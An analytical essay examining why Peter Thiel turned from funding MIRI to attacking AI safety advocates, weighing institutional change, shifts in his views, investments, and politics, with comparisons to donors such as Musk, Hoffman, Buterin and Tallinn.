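Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who debated Thiel in 2018, was among the donors OpenAI named at its launch. According to OpenAI's 2024 post about Musk, Hoffman paid for salaries and operations when Musk withheld money during his dispute with OpenAI over control. Hoffman's gifts are well documented, but like Musk's, they went to an organization whose main work was building AI.

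Hoffman has argued against a pause, most fully in *Superagency*, a book he published with Greg Beato in January 2025. He thinks developers should release AI in stages and correct its faults as people find them. This lets many people test it and have a say in what it becomes, he argues, while a pause would leave the problems undiscovered. The argument works well for faults that show up early and do limited damage, but badly for the one that worries Yudkowsky, a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to correct.

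Hoffman disagrees with people who want to halt AI, but there is no sign that he changed his position. He funded a laboratory that intended to build AI for everyone's benefit, and he still wants laboratories to do that.

### The donors against the three conditions

Jaan Tallinn, an early donor who did not become a critic, gave to MIRI, Bostrom's institute and other groups, according to Fortune, and still sits on the Future of Life Institute's board.

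The table covers only people whose views are on record. Most of the other large donors MIRI lists have never said publicly what they now think. Some may have quietly lost interest, as Thiel perhaps did for several years before he started to complain.

| Donor | Gave before 2020? | Paid for work on AI risk? | What they later attacked | Meets all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Yes, from 2005 | Yes, at MIRI | The movement, and the stronger forms of the idea | Yes |
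| Elon Musk | Yes, from 2015 | Yes, through the Future of Life Institute | Organizations, mainly OpenAI | No |
| Vitalik Buterin | Yes, by January 2018 | Yes, at MIRI | One organization's political methods | No |
| Reid Hoffman | Yes, from 2015 | Only in part, at OpenAI | Proposals for a pause | No |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes, from 2010–2011 | Yes, at MIRI and elsewhere | None of these | No |

One of the five, Thiel, meets all three conditions.

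## Explanations of Thiel's turn

Thiel says the institute changed while he stayed the same. Other people think he changed his mind, is protecting his investments, or let his politics determine his views on AI. Several of these explanations could be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | When he should turn | What he should say |
|---|---|---|
| The institute changed | As it becomes more pessimistic | His early writing already contains his present views |
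| He changed his mind | Whether or not the institute changes | Early and late views conflict, even on subjects unrelated to the institute |
| Money | As his AI holdings grow or regulation threatens them | He opposes rules that would cost him money |
| Politics | After he joins Donald Trump's side in 2016 | He attacks his political opponents |

Any explanation also has to account for more than one event. Thiel's known gifts ended by February 2014, but his first known public complaint about the institute came in November 2022, and his lectures on the Antichrist began in 2023. A cause from 2016 can't explain why the gifts ended, though it might explain the lectures.

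### "The Straussian Moment"

Thiel published two long essays while he was a donor, and they are the best check on his claim that he stayed the same. *The Straussian Moment*, published in 2007, responds to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He may have written it before his first gift in December 2005. According to the newsletter Unpopular Front, it probably dates from 2004. Botz-Bornstein's *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism* dates it to 2002, but the published text can't be that old, because it mentions Mel Gibson's 2004 film about the death of Jesus.

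Thiel began his 2007 essay "The Straussian Moment" by observing that technology now lets a tiny number of people do unprecedented damage. He wrote that the September 11 attacks had forced the West to accept more security and less freedom, and he mocked civil libertarians who hadn't noticed. Bostrom later built his vulnerable world hypothesis on much the same premise about technology.

Thiel then considered Carl Schmitt, who thought politics consists of telling friends from enemies. On this view, humanity cannot unite in one state unless aliens invade and give everyone a common enemy. Otherwise, people could unite only by giving up politics, and Schmitt feared that the Antichrist would bring this about by promising "peace and security." This is the central idea of Thiel's later lectures. Bullard's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* reports that Thiel learned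 of Schmitt from Palaver about 30 years ago, so he did not invent his theology to attack AI safety.

But the Antichrist of Thiel's 2025 lectures wants to stop all science, while the 2007 essay associates the Antichrist with technology. In a passage Thiel quotes there, the Antichrist is a magician who "subdues nature" and wins people over with comfort and convenience. Thiel compares the result to *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people content inside a simulation.

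Thiel also treated surveillance differently in the essay than he does now. Discussing the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who thought even the most just society needs spies, he suggested looking beyond the United Nations to Echelon, which he described as the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services and called "the decisive path to a truly global *pax Americana*." A worldwide peace that rests on secret surveillance is close to what he now warns about. He may not have been endorsing it, because he went on to argue that Strauss had missed something about human violence that Girard understood, and he ended by advising Christian leaders to choose peace in every close case. The essay does not discuss AI.

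### "The Optimistic Thought Experiment"

Thiel's essay "The Optimistic Thought Experiment," published in the Hoover Institution's journal *Policy Review* in 2008, briefly mentions AI. He listed "murderous robots" among the ways the world might end, along with global warming, engineered viruses and nuclear bombs in briefcases. He thought that if humanity destroyed itself completely, the most likely cause would be a runaway technological disaster. Those beliefs gave him an obvious reason to support a group that wanted to make AI safe. The Foresight Institute, which hosted the dinner where he had met Yudkowsky, recommended the essay to people who had heard him at the Singularity Summits.

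Most of the essay is about how to invest when the world might end. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if the world economy successfully unites, which has a one in ten chance, and that otherwise there is a catastrophe that nobody survives to collect from. Then

ordinary value of the share = 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10

But an investor who pays $50 doubles his money in every world where he is around to spend it, and loses only in worlds where money has stopped mattering. Thiel asks whether it could therefore make sense to pay any price up to $100.

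This weakens the case for reading his DeepMind investment as a sign that he did not fear AGI. By the essay's reasoning, even someone who expected AGI to kill everyone might want shares in a company building it, in case it didn't. But the reasoning has a serious flaw, because it assumes that the investor's actions don't affect whether the catastrophe happens. If his money makes the catastrophe more likely, he is putting everyone else at risk for private gain.

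In 2008 Thiel mainly feared that countries would fail to come together. "The real alternative to good globalization is world war," he wrote, and he called opposition to globalization incoherent as a program for the whole world. He also saw that globalization could end in worldwide tyranny, and he wanted a narrow path between tyranny and anarchy, as he still does. But by his 2024 Hoover Institution interview, he thought people should worry far more about a world state than about Armageddon.

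Some smaller contrasts support the same conclusion. In 2008 Thiel cited criminals who launder money through offshore banks as an example of the harm open borders can do, but in 2025 he complained that it had become hard to hide one's money. In 2008 he also scolded venture capitalists for ignoring "New Defense," technology that would protect people from destructive technology, which is close to what Buterin now wants to fund. In the later lectures, Thiel treats offers of safety with suspicion.

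Someone who thinks Thiel's views never changed could reply that he was writing in code and may already have feared world government more than he let on. He says in a footnote that he refers to the right kind of globalization only "between the lines," and he describes Hobbes's all-powerful ruler as "prince of this world," a biblical name for the devil. But if his praise of globalization can count as a hidden warning against it, no text could show that he changed his mind.

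### What Thiel changed his mind about

The essays only partly support Thiel's claim. His interest in the Antichrist and his fear of tyranny date from the years of his gifts or earlier. But he changed his mind about which danger was greater, and about whether the Antichrist would use technology or suppress it. The institute's growing pessimism about AI can't explain his new attitude to treaties and offshore banks.

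Thiel's stagnation thesis might partly explain his turn. Fortune (2014) reports that he had been arguing for it since about 2008. A person who thinks technology is moving too slowly will have less patience with people who fear it will move too fast, and in 2014 he said he worried less than Musk because AGI was arriving slowly. Yet he kept giving to the institute for at least five years after he took up the thesis, so it can't have turned him against the institute straight away.

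He may even have seen the institute as a remedy for stagnation. He told Fortune that he likes a gift to do some good by itself and also draw attention to "a broader set of issues." The Singularity Summits did that very well, and the institute did it much less well after selling the conference to concentrate on mathematical logic. This would explain why he lost interest around 2014 without any quarrel, but it is only a guess, and he did give $250,000 after the sale.

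*What Is It About Peter Thiel?* (Wiener, 2021) discusses Max Chafkin's biography of Thiel. Chafkin treats him as an ideologist who taught Silicon Valley to pursue technology with little regard for its dangers. The biography came out more than a year before Thiel publicly criticized the institute, so Chafkin wasn't basing this view on that quarrel. But the description fits Thiel in 2021 better than in 2008, when he wrote about runaway technological disaster and the need for defenses.

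Hagey attributes some guilt to Thiel. If Thiel regrets having helped Yudkowsky, that would explain why he has singled out a researcher who holds no public office, and why he warned Altman. But guilt doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, since he could feel guilty because the institute betrayed its purpose or because he now thinks its purpose was wrong.

### His AI holdings

Many critics think Thiel is defending his fortune. Maxima Online's *Aunar la inteligencia artificial y el anticristo* quotes the commentator Markku Siira, who finds it suspicious that the theology suits Thiel's investments so well and recommends looking at his accounts. The accounts are only partly public, but the main holdings with known dates are these:

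| Date | Holding | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Palantir, which he co-founded | |
| 2010 | DeepMind | $2.25 million invested |
| Spring 2023 | OpenAI, reportedly through Founders Fund | |
| June 30, 2026 | Thiel Macro: Amazon and seven energy companies | $418.7 million |
| September 30, 2026 | Thiel Macro: a chip fund, Amazon and three other companies | $460 million |

Thiel's hedge fund, Thiel Macro, sold its Nvidia shares in 2025, and its quarterly filings reported no holdings at the end of that year or the end of March 2026. Artvoice's *Peter Thiel Put $418 Million Into Eight Stocks* describes its return to the market as a bet that AI would run short of electricity rather than chips. Amazon was the largest holding at $118 million, and the rest was in energy. Three months later, Thiel Macro had sold its shares in four electric utilities, worth about $162 million, and put $161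 million into a fund of semiconductor companies, according to *Peter Thiel Depot*, an article on the German site AktienCheck.

These trades don't line up with what he was saying. He lectured in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, around the time the fund was selling Nvidia, and in Rome in March 2026, when it reported owning nothing. He attacked the pope at Aspen on June 30, when it held more than $400 million in companies that stood to gain from AI. The filings are also a poor guide to his wealth. Antena 3's *Cine este Peter Thiel, miliardarul din spatele Palantir* puts his fortune at about $35 billion, so

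Thiel Macro's reported holdings ÷ his fortune = $0.46 billion ÷ $35 billion ≈ 1.3%

Palantir is much more relevant to the charge. The AI boom of the last two years has sharply raised its share price, according to Qubit's *A világ egyik legbefolyásosabb techmilliárdosa szerint az Antikrisztus egy rossz amerikai elnök* (2026). A halt to AI development would probably make the price fall sharply.

Still, money does not explain well how the turn began. Thiel owned part of DeepMind while he was giving to the institute, so a stake in AI did not stop him from funding work on its risks. He first complained in public on November 4, 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and started the boom. Founders Fund reportedly bought its OpenAI shares only the following spring. A supporter of this explanation could fairly reply that DeepMind was a small investment and that nobody was threatening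 to regulate it, but that would mean money influenced him only in 2023 or later.

There are some signs of influence in those later years. In December 2024 he promoted Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI, by saying that the biggest risk with AI was not going big enough. He sounded much less worried there than he had with Robinson two months earlier, when he was not promoting a company. On the other hand, he keeps comparing AI with the internet of the late 1990s and doubting that it can end stagnation, which is an odd way to talk up an investment. (It is a good way to argue that AI doesn't need strict rules.)

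e-flux claims that his Antichrist stands for his business competitors. His 2019 attack on Google fits this, since Palantir wanted the kind of military work Google had given up. His later targets don't, because neither Greta Thunberg nor the pope sells software. The article calls enemies like these decoys, but on that reading any list of targets at all would confirm the theory.

### Trump, Vance and AI policy

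Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention in July 2016. JD Vance once worked at one of Thiel's investment funds, according to iefimerida's *Πίτερ Θιλ*, and Thiel later helped fund his Senate campaign. The alliance with Trump came too late to explain either the end of Thiel's known gifts or the disappointment he dates to 2015.

Thiel's support for Trump may have affected how he talked about AI afterward. He called AI communist in January 2018 and attacked Google before an audience of nationalist conservatives in 2019. At some point between 2008 and 2019, he had stopped treating globalization as the world's best hope. Daktilo1984 mentions commentators who think his nationalism might be a calculated move. It is just as possible that he gave up on globalization first and supported Trump for that reason. The published dates don't show which came first.

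Thiel's older politics matter more here than his support for Trump. According to Fortune, he has argued for 30 years that the regulatory state is the main obstacle to technological progress. This view didn't conflict with funding the institute in 2005, when it wanted to solve the problem itself and asked nothing of governments. But it gave him a very strong reason to oppose Yudkowsky once Yudkowsky called for governments to shut AI development down. Thiel could therefore have gone from donor to opponent without changing his politics, because the institute started asking for something else. This explanation is hard to distinguish from Thiel's own.

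Thiel may have influenced American policy on AI through his well-documented connections to the people who make it. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, worked with him at PayPal. *Peter Thiel Meets the Antichrist* (Angus, 2026), a hostile account, says that 16 men handpicked by Thiel joined the second Trump administration. In February 2025 Vance told an AI summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry, a warning Thiel would have welcomed.

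All this is evidence of access and agreement, but there is no public evidence of influence, such as a message, a meeting or an official's account connecting a particular decision to something Thiel asked for. Vance and Trump could each have formed their views without him, and Trump had many other supporters in the technology industry. Gestión's *IA enfrenta resurgimiento de oposición al avance tecnológico*, a November 2026 commentary, describes the opponents of AI regulation as Thiel's group, but it also says that the industry's leaders as a whole bet everything on Trump.

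By the autumn of 2026, Thiel was openly criticizing the administration. He told his Nashville audience on October 12 that the United States should not have gone to war with Iran, and he had said in September that Trump had filled his second administration with people who were loyal but not very smart, according to Qubit. He kept attacking people who fear AI during the same weeks, so loyalty to Trump can't be why he continues. But he also reassured the audience that Trump was probably not the Antichrist and warned that a bad choice in the 2028 election might bring the Antichrist to power. His politics seem to explain whom he accuses better than why he accuses anyone.

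### What the dates can settle

The dates are evidence against money or Trump as the reason Thiel stopped giving to the institute, and he says he noticed its pessimism only afterward. He more likely lost interest gradually, perhaps because he thought AGI was far away. His own explanation, the institute's pessimism, best accounts for his public complaint in November 2022. Yudkowsky had published "Death with Dignity" seven months earlier, and the boom in AI investment had not started.

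Timing alone can't show which explanation accounts for what Thiel has said since 2023. That year Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt, Founders Fund invested in OpenAI, governments began to take AI regulation seriously, and Thiel started lecturing on the Antichrist. Whether his motive was sincere belief, concern for his investments or Republican politics, he would have had reason to speak up at about the same time.

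Other evidence could still distinguish between these explanations. Letters from 2013 to 2015 might show why Thiel stopped giving. It would also be much harder to attribute his views to party loyalty or financial interest if he attacked strict AI controls proposed by a Republican president, and AI restrictions that enriched Palantir, as fiercely as he attacks Obama and the pope.
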